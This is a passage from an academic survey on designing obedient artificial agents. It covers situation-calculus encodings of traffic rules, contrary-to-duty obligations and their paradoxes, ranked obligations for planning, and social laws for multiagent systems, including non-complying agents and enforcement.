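But this belief would be false, because *adv* takes the robot to 5. Suppose the robot's goal is to be at 4 one step from now. According to its beliefs, *adv* achieves this just as well as waiting, so the planner could choose *adv*. The robot would then run the light while believing it had stayed at 4. The habit formula is mistaken because it expresses a rule about what the robot should do as a prediction of where it will be.

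### Three repairs

Each repair below first removes the habit from the belief axiom, so the robot correctly predicts that *adv* would take it to 5. The repairs differ in where they put the rule instead.

A designer could put it in the action's precondition. The situation calculus has a predicate Poss(a, s), which is true when action a is possible in situation s. The rule then becomes

Poss(*adv*, s) → ¬∃x (Bposition(x, s) ∧ Bred(x + 1, s))

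so *adv* is impossible whenever the robot believes there is a red light ahead. McIlraith treats some physical constraints this way. In the power plant, the pump and a manual filling system can't both be on, so she makes it a precondition of turning on manual filling that the pump is off. According to Thielscher, some constraints produce indirect effects and others produce hidden preconditions, and their syntax doesn't show which. A red light doesn't physically hold the robot in place, so the rule is better suited to preconditions.

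Forbidding *adv* while leaving the habit in the belief axiom would not be enough. McIlraith requires consistency only for possible actions, so the contradiction after *adv* would no longer violate her condition. But the robot could still reverse from 4, and it would then believe both that it is at 3, because it moved, and that it is at 4, because of the habit.

This repair makes Poss cover both what the robot can't do and what it mustn't do, which erases the difference between the traffic jam and the red light. A separate predicate for acceptable actions would preserve that difference.

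Another repair is to leave the theory of actions unchanged and have the planner discard plans that break the rule. After each step of a possible plan, the planner checks whether the robot would believe it was at a point with a red light, and abandons the plan if so. This check also catches a robot at 6 that reverses onto 5 during a red light, a violation the habit misses because it covers only the light ahead. The planner does some unnecessary work, since it has to consider a forbidden step before rejecting it.

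The rule could also reject goals. Demolombe and Pozos Parra suggest this in their conclusion, where a robot that believes it can't stop at a crossing with a red light rejects the goal of waiting for someone there. The planner then doesn't work on a goal that would be a violation. But the other two repairs are still needed, because the robot could pursue an acceptable goal, reaching 6, in an unacceptable way, by driving through a red light at 5.

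Discarding plans that break the rule is the best general fix, because the theory of actions still describes only what would happen and the designer states the rule once, in a form close to the original. For a robot with a single rule about a single action, an extra precondition may be simpler.

### The case for the narrower aim

Demolombe and Pozos Parra defend their approach mainly on practical grounds. Once an agent has decided to respect social conventions, a designer can handle its obligations with the same method used for the physical constraints the agent believes in. An agent that wants to avoid punishment must consider social rules when it plans, and the method is meant to help it do so. To prove that a constraint always holds, the designer only has to check that it holds at the start and that every action preserves it.

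They also claim that the theory is easy to implement. They write that Reiter's results on regression justify a simple program in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, provided that the initial database is closed, meaning that anything it doesn't list as true counts as false. The paper includes no such program and reports no tests.

McIlraith makes a similar claim about her own axioms and outlines the conversion. Each "if and only if" becomes a one-way rule, and Prolog treats as false whatever it can't prove. She warns that the axioms can become extremely long when a designer adds constraints to them.

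None of this shows that designing obedient agents is better than modelling the ideal world, and Demolombe and Pozos Parra don't argue that it is. They say only that they are not interested in how the ideal world evolves. But there is a good argument for their choice. To decide whether to enter a crossing, the robot needs to know where it is and what colour the light is, which are both ordinary fluents. The rule stays the same whatever the robot does, so the theory doesn't need an axiom to carry it from one situation to the next, and no second frame problem arises. The theory also has no set of ideal situations that could become empty and so make every statement obligatory.

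A designer with a perfect theory of obligations would still have to connect the agent's obligations to its actions. A robot with a few fixed rules may need only that connection, which the designer can build without a general theory.

Obedience of this kind is also fairly easy to verify. Suppose the robot starts outside the crossing, its beliefs are always correct, the light never turns red while the robot is on the crossing, and the planner discards any plan that would put the robot there on red. Then the robot is never on the crossing during a red light. If it does break the rule, at least one of these assumptions must be false, so an engineer can find the fault by checking them.

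The argument is weaker for duties that depend on the past. An agent that must notify a manager after locking a door has to remember that it locked the door and hasn't yet notified the manager. A designer can record this in an ordinary fluent, which locking makes true and notifying makes false. But that fluent is true exactly when the duty is in force, so it represents the duty under another name. A few such fluents are manageable, but an agent with hundreds of contracts would need a theory of how obligations change after all.

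### What the robot cannot represent

Even after a successful repair, the robot has no concept of a violation. If it enters the crossing on red and then leaves, it updates its beliefs about its position and the light, but no fluent records what happened. A situation contains the full sequence of actions, so a program could check the real position and the real light after each one. But somebody would have to write that check separately, and the theory would still have no way to attach a fine or a duty to report the incident.

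The robot also can't reason about what other agents ought to do, because its habit concerns only its own position. A human driver crosses on green partly because drivers on the other road have a red light and are supposed to stop. An obedient robot could be given a prediction that they will stop, but it couldn't infer this from their duty or recognise that a driver who failed to stop had done wrong. It also can't represent what another agent believes about the light, because belief fluents concern only ordinary facts.

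When the rules change, a person has to revise the agent. Suppose a city starts to allow vehicles through red lights at night. If the habit is part of the belief axiom, the designer has to write a new habit formula, work out the new condition in ψ′, rewrite the axiom and check P1 to P5 again. Putting the rule in the planner makes the change easier, but the robot still can't make it itself. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues point out that designers can't program an agent to comply with norms they don't know at design time. They propose a general mechanism that lets agents adapt to norms while running.

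Translating a rule into behaviour also takes judgement. Demolombe and Pozos Parra acknowledge that it isn't clear how an obligation should map onto an agent's beliefs, and they offer no general procedure. They translate "don't be on the crossing when the light is red" as "don't move when there is a red light ahead". The translated rule is too weak because it allows the robot to reverse onto a crossing, and too strong because it forbids a robot waiting at a light from backing away.

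### Violations through ignorance

An obedient robot can still break a rule if it is wrong about its position or the light. Suppose the robot believes it is at 3, but its wheels have slipped and it is at 4. It expects to move to 4, where there is no light, so it considers the move lawful and performs *adv*. It then enters the crossing at 5 while the light there is red, believing it is at 4.

Performing *sense* should correct the robot's mistake by making it believe it is at 5. With the axiom as printed, the habit interferes here too, because the robot believed it was at 4 with a red light ahead and keeps that belief even after sensing that it is at 5. Removing the habit from the axiom lets the new reading replace the false belief.

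The robot needs another way to sense the light, because the *sense* action reads only its position, and the paper gives no axiom for its beliefs about the light. The habit applies only when the robot believes that the light is red, so it doesn't stop a robot that can't see the light. A more cautious designer could let the robot move to the next point only if it believes that point has a green light or no light. The robot would then wait if its camera produced no reading, but it would still commit a violation if the camera mistook red for green.

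For a robot that discovers it is on a crossing during a red light, Demolombe and Pozos Parra offer a recovery rule:

Bposition(x, s) ∧ Bred(x, s) → Bposition(x + 1, do(a, s))

They intend this formula to make the robot move on and clear the crossing. But like the habit, the formula is a prediction about every action. If the robot reverses from 5, it believes both that it is at 4, because it moved, and that it is at 6, because of the recovery rule. The designer should turn this rule into an instruction as well, to choose *adv* when the robot believes it is on a crossing with a red light.

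That instruction works only if the next point is clear. If the robot is stuck on a crossing at 5 and there is another red light at 6, the recovery rule requires it to move to 6, but the habit requires it to stay at 5. Neither formula takes priority, so the designer has to decide whether the robot should keep blocking the first crossing or run the second light.

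## What should an obedient agent do once a rule has been broken?

Suppose a robot is on a crossing when the light turns red. The rule "stay off the crossing on red" doesn't determine whether it should now drive on, back up or wait. Demolombe and Pozos Parra's recovery rule, which requires the robot to drive on, is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that applies once an agent has violated another obligation. In a household example that Claßen and Delgrande mention, a robot should leave an antique vase alone but should be gentle if it has to move the vase.

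An obedient agent may need such a rule because of its own mistake, for example if a camera error makes it mistake the vase for a cheap jug, or because of what other agents have done. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Deontic Logic*, Paul McNamara describes a parent whose duty to lock the front door at night exists only because people have broken the norms against theft and murder.

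### The gentle murder

Standard deontic logic, in which a statement is obligatory if it is true in every ideal situation, can't express the rule about the vase. James Forrester showed the problem in 1984 with another example. Smith should not murder Jones, but if he does, he should do it gently. Smith does murder Jones. Let m mean "Smith murders Jones" and g mean "Smith murders Jones gently".

| Step | Formula | Reason |
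|---|---|---|
| 1 | O¬m | Smith should not murder Jones |
| 2 | m → Og | If he does, he should do it gently |
| 3 | m | He does |
| 4 | Og | From steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | g → m | A gentle murder is a murder |
| 6 | Om | From steps 4 and 5, because whatever follows from an obligatory statement is also obligatory |
| 7 | Om ∧ O¬m | From steps 1 and 6 |

So Smith ought to murder Jones, because he is going to. In any ideal situation, he would then both murder Jones and not murder him. That is impossible, so no situation could be ideal, but standard deontic logic requires at least one ideal situation. By the same reasoning, once the robot moved the vase, it would be obliged to move it.

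A designer could replace step 2 with O(m → g), which puts the whole conditional inside the obligation. This removes the contradiction, but the rule then gives no guidance. Smith murders nobody in the ideal situations, so "if Smith murders Jones, he does it gently" and "if Smith murders Jones, he does it brutally" are both trivially true in all of them.

### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm had published a related puzzle in 1963. Adapted to an artificial agent, it consists of four sentences:

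1. The agent ought to help its neighbours.
2. If it helps, it ought to tell them it is coming.
3. If it doesn't help, it ought not to tell them it is coming.
4. It doesn't help.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. In the current version of the *Deontic Logic* entry, McNamara and Frederik Van De Putte give three ways of writing them in standard deontic logic, but each either makes the sentences inconsistent or makes one follow from the others. Let h mean that the agent helps and t that it tells the neighbours. All three versions write the duty to help as Oh and the fact that the agent doesn't help as ¬h, so the table shows only the two conditionals.

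| If it helps, it ought to tell | If it doesn't, it ought not to tell | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | The agent ought to tell and ought not to tell |
| O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | The conditional about not helping follows from Oh |
| h → Ot | ¬h → O¬t | The conditional about helping follows from ¬h |

In the top row, in every ideal situation the agent helps and therefore tells the neighbours, so it ought to tell them. But it doesn't actually help, so it also ought not to tell them.

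The other two versions are consistent only because one of the rules has become empty. If the agent helps in every ideal situation, there are no ideal situations in which it doesn't help, so any claim about such situations is true. Similarly, an ordinary "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so if the agent doesn't help, "if it helps, it ought to tell them" and "if it helps, it ought not to tell them" are both true.

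Logicians have tried many remedies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups them partly by whether they change the obligation operator, the word "if", the treatment of actions and agents, or the treatment of time.

### Better and worse violations

Both puzzles arise because standard deontic logic divides situations only into ideal and non-ideal ones. A robot that lifts the vase gently and one that knocks it off the shelf both end up in non-ideal situations, which the logic doesn't distinguish. Obligations depend only on the ideal situations, where nobody moves the vase, so they can't depend on how a robot moves it.

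A *conditional* or *dyadic* obligation, written O(q | p), means that, given p, q ought to be true. McNamara and Van De Putte present an early account, from Bengt Hansson in 1969, that ranks situations from better to worse. O(q | p) is true if q is true in all the best situations among those where p is true. In an unconditional obligation, p is trivially true, so the comparison includes every situation.

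In the vase example, the best situations are those in which the robot leaves the vase alone, followed by those in which it moves the vase gently, and then those in which it moves it roughly. The robot ought not to move the vase, because the best situations overall are ones in which it doesn't. If it does move the vase, it ought to be gentle, because the gentle situations are the best of those in which the vase is moved. The two obligations don't conflict because each depends on the best situations in a different set.

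Kalala and colleagues dropped the levels of ideality in Demolombe and Herzig's account, which they consider a simplification. But contrary-to-duty obligations depend on the lower levels, so a model without those levels has to handle violations in some other way.

An agent also has to know when a conditional obligation gives it an unconditional one. If the robot had an unconditional duty to move the vase gently merely because it will move it, Forrester's contradiction would return. McNamara and Van De Putte describe a more cautious principle, by which the agent may infer the unconditional duty only if the condition is *settled*, for example because nobody can now change it. A robot that is about to pick up the vase can still leave it alone, and should. If it is already holding the vase and has to put it down somewhere, it can only choose how to do so.

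### Rules about programs

Claßen and Delgrande added conditional obligations to the situation calculus in 2020. They write their rules in GOLOG, a programming language for building complex actions from the calculus's primitive actions. A GOLOG program can test a condition, perform actions in sequence or leave a choice open, as in "walk or sing".

They add three features that rules need. An action can have *aspects*, such as gently or noisily, so that moving the vase gently is a special case of moving the vase. Two programs can apply jointly, so the agent does only what both allow. For example, "walk or sing" joined with "sing or talk" allows only singing. A program can also be negated, so a rule can require the agent not to do something.

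Claßen and Delgrande restrict negation to programs that last exactly one action. Not executing such a program means performing some other single action. If "not eating a pizza" instead covered every pair of situations that eating a pizza doesn't connect, travelling back in time to the initial situation, S₀, would count as not eating a pizza.

A rule has the form δ ⇒ γ, meaning that if the agent is committed to δ, it ought to do γ. If moving the vase is the only way of touching it, the robot has two rules:

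- *The ban*: whatever the robot does, it ought to do something other than move the vase.
- *The gentleness rule*: if the robot moves the vase, it ought to move it gently.

A procedure derives the ranking from the rules, so the designer doesn't supply it. Claßen and Delgrande adapted this procedure from methods for reasoning about what is normally the case. It starts with all the rules and finds the actions that comply with every one, which here are all the actions except moving the vase.

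The procedure then checks, for each rule, whether the agent could meet the rule's condition while complying with the whole set. The ban applies whatever the robot does, so its condition is always met. The gentleness rule applies only if the robot moves the vase, which it can't do while complying with the whole set. Claßen and Delgrande call such a rule *exceptional*. The procedure keeps only the exceptional rules and repeats the check. Without the ban, the robot can move the vase and still comply by being gentle, so the gentleness rule is no longer exceptional and the next set is empty.

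This gives three sets of rules, numbered from 0. An action's rank is the number of the first set it complies with, and every action complies with the empty set.

| Action | Set 0: both rules | Set 1: gentleness rule | Set 2: no rules | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust the shelf | complies | complies | complies | 0 |
| Move the vase gently | breaks the ban | complies | complies | 1 |
| Move the vase roughly | breaks both | breaks the rule | complies | 2 |

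Claßen and Delgrande derive the same three ranks for Smith's actions: 0 for anything other than murder, 1 for a gentle murder and 2 for any other murder.

They then define γ as obligatory given δ if the outcomes of γ are exactly the best-ranked outcomes of δ. If the robot moves the vase, moving it gently is obligatory. Moving it, gently or not, isn't obligatory, because that includes rough moves, which rank worse. This blocks step 6 of Forrester's derivation. It also solves an older puzzle, in which a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it.

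### When rules conflict

Claßen and Delgrande distinguish the rules from the obligations derived from the ranking. The rules are *prima facie* obligations, general principles that may conflict. An *all-things-considered* obligation is what the agent ought to do in a particular situation after weighing these principles.

They illustrate this with table manners. In general, people ought not to eat with their hands, but if they eat pizza, they ought to. The procedure classifies the pizza rule as exceptional, so it overrides the general rule for somebody eating pizza. Eating pizza by hand has rank 1 and eating it with cutlery has rank 2.

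But not eating pizza has rank 0, as long as the person doesn't eat something else by hand. The agent therefore ought to avoid pizza, although neither rule was meant to imply this. Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge the problem and trace it to their procedure, which was designed for reasoning about what is normal rather than what ought to be.

The pizza rule and the gentleness rule have the same structure, but the pizza rule describes a legitimate exception, while the gentleness rule describes a way to limit the damage. Moving the vase gently is still a violation, so its rank of 1 is correct. Eating pizza by hand isn't a violation and should have rank 0. The designer can get this rank by making the general rule forbid eating anything except pizza by hand.

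The procedure also fails when two rules require opposite things in the same circumstances. One rule requires the robot stuck between two red lights to move forward, and another forbids it. No action complies with both rules, so both are exceptional and remain in every later set. No set is ever compliable, so by Claßen and Delgrande's definition no action has a rank.

Adding a more specific rule for robots stuck between two red lights wouldn't help. The procedure computes the ranking for a particular situation, and in this one the conditions of all three rules are already true, so the more specific rule would get no priority and the original conflict would remain. The designer has to change one of the conflicting rules, for example by requiring the robot to clear a crossing only if the way ahead isn't red.

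### Before and afterwards

The rules about the vase and the pizza are *non-temporal*, because they concern how the agent performs a single action. Chisholm's example needs *temporal* rules, which concern what the agent does immediately before or after another action. In Claßen and Delgrande's version, whatever the agent has just done, it ought to help next. If it is going to help, it ought to tell the neighbours immediately beforehand, and if it isn't going to help, it ought not to tell them.

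The procedure gives rank 0 to telling and then helping. Any pair of actions that doesn't start with telling has rank 1. Telling and then doing something other than helping has the worst rank, 2. This is a sensible answer to Chisholm's puzzle, since an agent that isn't going to help does better not to say that it will.

But the ranking is coarse. An agent that turns up unannounced and helps gets rank 1, and so does one that silently stays at home, even though the first broke only the rule about telling and the second failed to help. Once an action fails to comply with the full set of rules, the procedure ignores every rule that isn't exceptional, including the duty to help.

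### Building the ranking into a planner

An agent doesn't have to run this procedure while it acts. Claßen and Delgrande compile its result into an ordinary theory of actions by adding a numerical fluent, *ideal*, which counts how far the agent has strayed. Despite its name, a higher number is worse. It starts at 0, and each action adds its rank:

ideal(do(a, s)) = ideal(s) + bad(a, s)

For the vase, bad(a, s) is 0 if a does not move the vase, 1 if a moves it gently and 2 if a moves it roughly. Temporal rules also need fluents that record what the agent has just done, such as whether its last action was telling the neighbours.

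A standard planner can then look for a plan that reaches the goal with the lowest total, without needing deontic logic or a set of ideal situations. Claßen and Delgrande prove that, under certain conditions, the fluent always equals the total from the original ranking. They also note that the situation calculus is closely related to widely used planning languages, so existing planners could use the compiled rules.

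The total never goes down, so the agent can't make up for a violation, but it still has a reason to behave well afterwards. If the robot has already moved the vase roughly, every plan it could now follow starts from a total of 2, and the planner still prefers the plan that adds the least.

Adding up ranks can defeat the purpose of a contrary-to-duty rule, however. Suppose the vase is blocking the robot's path, and the robot can either move it gently three times, for a total of 3, or shove it aside once, for a total of 2. The planner chooses the shove because its total is lower. The ranks only put the actions in order, but adding them makes a rough move count as exactly twice as bad as a gentle one.

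A designer can avoid this by making the penalty for one rough move higher than the total penalty for all the gentle moves a plan could contain. If plans have at most 100 steps, a penalty of 101 is enough. Claßen and Delgrande present the sum as one option among many.

Temporal rules cause a different problem. Under the compiled axiom for Chisholm's example, any action costs 1 unless the agent has just told the neighbours it is coming. So after the agent tells them and helps, its next action costs 1 again, whatever it is, because the rule requires help after every action. The theory doesn't represent duties the agent has already fulfilled.

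Claßen and Delgrande show that the conditions on the compilation hold if the rules mention no fluents and test only aspects such as gentleness. The colour of a light is a fluent, so this result doesn't cover the rule about crossings for the robot at the red light. The conditions also require that the theory always determine whether a rule is exceptional, which it may not do if the agent doesn't know the relevant facts. Claßen and Delgrande leave this kind of ignorance out of scope.

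For a single rule, a designer can write the cost by hand, giving *adv* a cost of 1 whenever the robot believes there is a red light ahead. Demolombe and Pozos Parra's belief fluents would express that condition.

### Deadlines and compensation

Temporal rules in the 2020 system apply only to consecutive actions. Suppose the agent tells its neighbours it is coming, buys supplies at a hardware shop and then helps. Because it went shopping immediately after telling them, it gets the worst rank.

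Claßen and Delgrande's follow-up paper, *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, introduces rules about what the agent intends to do within a fixed number of actions. With a limit of three actions, the sequence of telling, shopping and helping has rank 0, while telling and then failing to help within the limit has rank 2. The paper also extends the compilation to these rules, though without a theorem like the earlier one.

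They also define negation for programs of more than one action, which has odd results. Suppose a program allows the agent to do a, or a and then b, and requires c afterwards. An agent that does a, then b, then c has carried out the program, but it also counts as not having carried it out, because it did a and then something other than c.

In the same paper, Claßen and Delgrande compare their approach with one by Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in which each norm has its own marker that becomes true when an agent violates it. With three norms, a state with one marker is better than a state with all three. Claßen and Delgrande object that the designer has to specify which combinations are worse than others, and the number of combinations grows exponentially, reaching 1,024 with ten norms. However, unlike a single total, the markers show which norm the agent violated, which a robot would need to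 know if it had to report its violations.

Kalala and colleagues take another approach in their 2025 taxonomy of obligations. They give each duty a set of *compensation* duties, which come into force when an agent violates the original duty. For example, a robot that has broken the vase might have to tell its owner and sweep up the pieces. The violation counts as compensated once the agent has met all the compensation duties. To keep the model simple, they assume that no agent ever violates a compensation duty, and they treat compensation as an action that must happen once a violation makes it possible.

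Compensation can't replace the gentleness rule, because the robot has to be gentle during the violation and compensation begins only afterward. Without levels of ideality, the robot also has no reason under the model to prefer a less harmful violation. A complete design would need both a ranking for choosing between violations and compensation duties for dealing with the consequences.

### How much of the ideal world does the agent need?

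To choose between violations, an obedient agent needs only a ranking of its own options, which is much less than the model of the ideal world that Kalala and colleagues tried to build. The theory attaches costs to the agent's actions, so it doesn't have to track how a set of ideal situations changes. If the agent has finitely many options and each has a cost, at least one has the lowest cost, so the ranking can't collapse as the set of ideal situations did.

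But an agent that only minimises total cost isn't obedient. Suppose a robot's owner asks it to clean the whole shelf, including the spot under the vase. A planner that minimises cost will move the vase gently, because every plan that reaches the goal involves moving it. An obedient robot should leave that spot dusty. The contrary-to-duty rule applies if the robot *has to* move the vase, and wanting to finish the task doesn't force it to do so.

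The designer can preserve obedience by controlling when the robot uses the ranking. The planner first discards every plan that breaks a rule, as in the best repair of the 2009 theory. If no plan is left, the robot gives up the goal and waits. It uses the ranking only when every available action, including waiting, would break a rule. This can happen if it picks up the vase by mistake or is on a crossing during a red light.

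If a robot is stuck between two red lights, the designer could assign a penalty of 1 to waiting on the first crossing and a penalty of 2 to entering the second. The robot would then wait until the light ahead changed. The designer has to make this choice because the procedure for deriving ranks can't resolve the conflict.

Some duties require more than a ranking. To report a violation once and then stop, the robot has to remember what it did and whether it has already told somebody. A few extra fluents can store this, as with the duty to notify a manager. If the robot's duties also depend on deadlines, or on which rules other agents have broken, the designer needs a theory of how obligations begin and end, but that theory still doesn't need ideal situations.

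## Can obedience be secured by designing rules for the whole system?

A robot can obey every rule and still end up stuck between two red lights with no lawful move. The fault is in the rules, so a better robot wouldn't help. A designer who sets the rules for all the robots can avoid the problem by choosing rules that always leave an obedient robot a lawful move.

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) calls such rules *social laws*. A social law is a set of restrictions on agents' actions that a designer fixes before the system runs. The paper presents social laws as a middle course between central programming and negotiation. A single programmer could write the software for every robot and work out all the interactions, but a Stanford project planned to fill a building with about a hundred robots, and members of the department would program each one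 separately. Robots could instead negotiate whenever their paths crossed, but they might then have to negotiate at every step.

A rule that robots keep right prevents head-on collisions without a central programmer or negotiation. Each programmer gives up some plans, and in return can predict more of what the other robots will do. The rule works only if every programmer obeys it.

### Robots on a grid

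Shoham and Tennenholtz test the idea on m robots that move around a grid of n × n points. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays where it is, and two robots collide if they are at the same point. Robots receive destinations at random times and try to reach them quickly or with little energy. A normal move takes one unit of time and one of energy, but the first move after a stop takes more, c units of each.

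If the robots can't sense one another, the law makes them all follow the same closed loop. A robot goes up the right-hand column and left along the top row. It then winds back and forth down the grid, turning back one column short of the right-hand edge, until it reaches the bottom row, which it follows to the right-hand corner. As printed, the rule would send a robot off the bottom of the grid just before that corner, so the bottom row needs an exception. Every robot advances one point per step, so the gaps between them never change and they never collide.

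The loop is safe but slow. On a grid of 100 × 100 points, a robot must take 9,999 steps to reach the point directly behind it. The law also leaves the robot's programmer nothing to plan.

Robots that can sense others one point away can do much better, but familiar traffic rules aren't enough. If four robots reach a crossing together and each gives way to the robot on its right, none ever moves. Shoham and Tennenholtz lay a network of one-way streets over the grid. Neighbouring streets run in opposite directions, with blocks of 2m × 2m points between them. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it enters a block.

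Robots enter each block along its lowest row, wait, and then travel to a fixed point in exactly 4m − 2 steps, passing their destinations on the way. Because they all take the same number of steps, a robot that entered earlier is always closer to that point than one that entered later, so the two can't collide. From the fixed point, every robot follows the same path out of the block.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that this law prevents collisions. A robot that could reach its destination in t steps on an empty grid needs t + 2n steps, plus an amount that becomes negligible on large grids. A trip of n steps therefore takes about three times as long as it would alone. Long trips need hardly any extra energy, since a robot can switch off while it waits. If restarting takes little energy, for example when c is 1.5, the designer can drop the waiting rule, and trips take only about one and a half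 times as long. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggest that building robots that use little energy to accelerate may matter more than giving them sophisticated communication.

These results assume that the robots move in step, are few compared with the width of the grid, and all obey.

### When is a social law useful?

A law forbidding all movement would also prevent collisions, so a designer needs a definition of a good law that excludes it. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model, a constraint forbids an action a in every state where a condition φ is true. A social law contains at most one constraint for each action. A *legal plan* specifies a permitted action for every state.

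The designer then picks *focal states*, the states agents may need to reach, such as the points of the grid. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, some legal plan takes an agent from s₁ to s₂ whatever the other agents do within the law. A legal plan needs a permitted action in every state, so a law that leaves a robot between two red lights with no permitted action is not useful.

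A stricter law makes the results of an agent's actions more predictable, but it also removes actions that the agent's planner might have used. Without traffic rules, for example, a car turning left at an intersection may complete the turn or collide with another car. With suitable rules in force, its planner can predict that the turn will succeed.

This interaction makes useful laws hard to find. The problem is NP-complete, so a designer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case as the number of states grows. To prove this, Shoham and Tennenholtz start from a standard hard problem, finding truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". They construct an agent that must pass through one state for each clause. In the state for this example clause, the agent can move on by performing the action for x, but that action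 works only if the law forbids the action for "not x". Choosing what to forbid therefore amounts to choosing truth values for all the clauses at once.

The problem is manageable under some restrictions, such as when an agent's state consists of a few separate components, like its location and the position of its arm, and only a fixed number of laws affect each one. For example, traffic rules may affect a robot's location, but a rule about shutting windows may not. The designer also has to find the law only once, before the system runs, so a slow search may be acceptable.

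A useful law can still forbid more than it needs to, as the closed loop does. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, look for useful laws with as few constraints as possible. If an agent's abilities or goals change, such a law gives it the most freedom to change its behaviour without interfering with the others.

### Other aims, and laws that change

In 2007, Wiebe van der Hoek, Mark Roberts and Michael Wooldridge restated the problem in a logic that can express what a group of agents is able to bring about. The designer's aim can then be any formula of the logic, for example that two trains are never in a tunnel at once. The problem divides into three questions:

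- *Effectiveness*: does this law achieve the aim?
- *Feasibility*: does any law achieve it?
- *Synthesis*: if so, what is one such law?

*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) uses a simpler logic and models the system as a graph, in which arrows between states represent agents' actions. A law forbids some of these arrows but must leave at least one out of every state. To test whether a law is effective, a program deletes the forbidden arrows and checks whether the formula holds in the remaining graph, which takes polynomial time. The test treats an obedient agent the same as one that is unable to disobey.

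In this model, a law forbids the same actions whenever the same state recurs. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, show that such a law can't achieve some aims. Suppose a factory makes one item at a time and two customers keep placing orders. When both are waiting, the law can either forbid the factory from serving one of them or leave the choice open. If it forbids serving one, that customer waits forever, and if it leaves the choice open, the factory may keep choosing the same customer. A law that keeps track of whose turn it is solves the problem. But deciding whether a law with memory can achieve a given aim is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

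Huang and colleagues assume that all the agents know the law and conform to it. They also study whether a newcomer could learn the law by taking part, which matters because an obedient agent respects only the constraints it believes apply. A designer can check in polynomial time whether a newcomer will eventually recognise the rules however it behaves. Checking whether the newcomer could do so by choosing its moves well is PSPACE-complete, and therefore probably much harder.

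### What happens when some agents disobey

At the end of their paper, Shoham and Tennenholtz ask how vulnerable a society is to rogue agents. Their closed loop is extremely vulnerable because every robot passes through every point and none can sense the others. If one robot stops, the robot behind will eventually hit it.

Ågotnes and colleagues expect some non-compliance in any large system. An agent may never receive the rules, may decide that breaking them is in its interest, or may be destructive, like a computer virus. They therefore ask which agents have to comply for a law to work.

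In their example, four agents at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs:

| Agent | What it needs at the same time |
|---|---|
| a | printer and PC |
| b | printer and scanner |
| c | scanner and PC |
| d | scanner |

The agents take turns. The law requires an agent holding everything it needs to release it all on its next turn. The aim is for every agent to keep getting everything it needs.

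If a ignores the law, it can keep the printer forever and b will never print. The same is true the other way round, so both have to comply. But their compliance isn't enough, because c and d could keep both scanners, leaving b without one. If either c or d also complies, one scanner stays in circulation and the law works. The groups {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are each *sufficient*, which means that the aim is achieved whenever all their members comply, whether or not anybody else does. In symbols, a group C is sufficient if

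K † (η↾C′) ⊨ φ for every group C′ that includes C

where K is the graph, φ is the aim, η↾C′ contains the forbidden arrows that belong to members of C′, and † deletes them.

The law in the example still works if c or d is the only defector, but it fails if a or b defects. A designer who knows how many agents might defect, but not which ones, therefore can't rely on it even against a single defector. The example also assumes that everyone follows some other rules, including one against taking equipment they don't need. If d could break that rule by seizing the printer, no group without d would be sufficient.

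Deciding whether a group is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general. The difficulty comes from aims that require something to remain possible, since compliance by agents outside the group can remove that possibility. If the aim is that something always or never happens, extra compliance can't defeat the aim, so the designer needs to check only the case in which nobody outside the group complies.

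### Rules that reward obedience

Another approach is to choose rules that agents have their own reasons to follow. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that the theory of social laws had assumed obedience, and that some laws might be irrational to follow when agents have different designers.

*Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that searches for rules that are rational to follow. The program detects situations in simulated traffic where cars collide, generates several possible norms for each, and gives different norms to different cars. Norms that perform better than average spread to more cars, and the others die out. A norm is *evolutionarily stable* if, once most agents have adopted it, none of them can do better by switching.

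In one of their situations, two cars meet at a junction. A car scores 1 if it drives through safely, 0.7 if it stops and 0 if it collides. Suppose every other car gives way to the left, so the car on the right stops. The table shows how a newcomer would do under each of the four possible norms, calculated from these scores assuming that a car goes whenever its norm allows and is equally likely to be on either side.

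| Newcomer's norm | Score on the left | Score on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to the left | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Always give way | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Never give way | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Give way to the right | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |

When every other car gives way to the left, a newcomer does best by doing the same, so that norm is stable. By symmetry, giving way to the right is stable too. "Always give way" isn't stable, because a car that never stops scores 1 every time among cars that always do. Morales and colleagues report that their system finds stable sets of norms that avoid collisions, though they tested it only in simulation.

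This kind of stability depends on another car being there. At the junction, a driver who breaks the norm by driving on from the right hits another car, so they gain only if they would rather crash than wait. The bus driver at a red light with a clear road ahead would probably get across and save time. A rule to give way can therefore be self-enforcing, unlike a rule to stop at an empty crossing. Ågotnes and colleagues add that no incentive-compatible rules exist for some aims, and that even where they exist, large open systems will contain agents that behave irrationally.

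### Blocking violations and punishing them

When agents have reason to break a rule, a designer can make violations impossible through regimentation, as the school did with its barrier. The alternative is *enforcement*, which leaves violations possible but detects and sanctions them.

In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt describe two ways to regiment an automated auction. The auction software can block the transmission of forbidden bids, or its designer can redefine a valid bid so that forbidden ones have no effect. If bidders must take turns, the software has to identify who sent each bid and check whose turn it is before the bid takes effect. It must also control every channel through which a bid could count. It needs no information about the bidders' programs or motives, but it can't stop two bidders from agreeing elsewhere to keep the price down.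 Artikis and colleagues consider the opportunities for effective regimentation "usually very limited".

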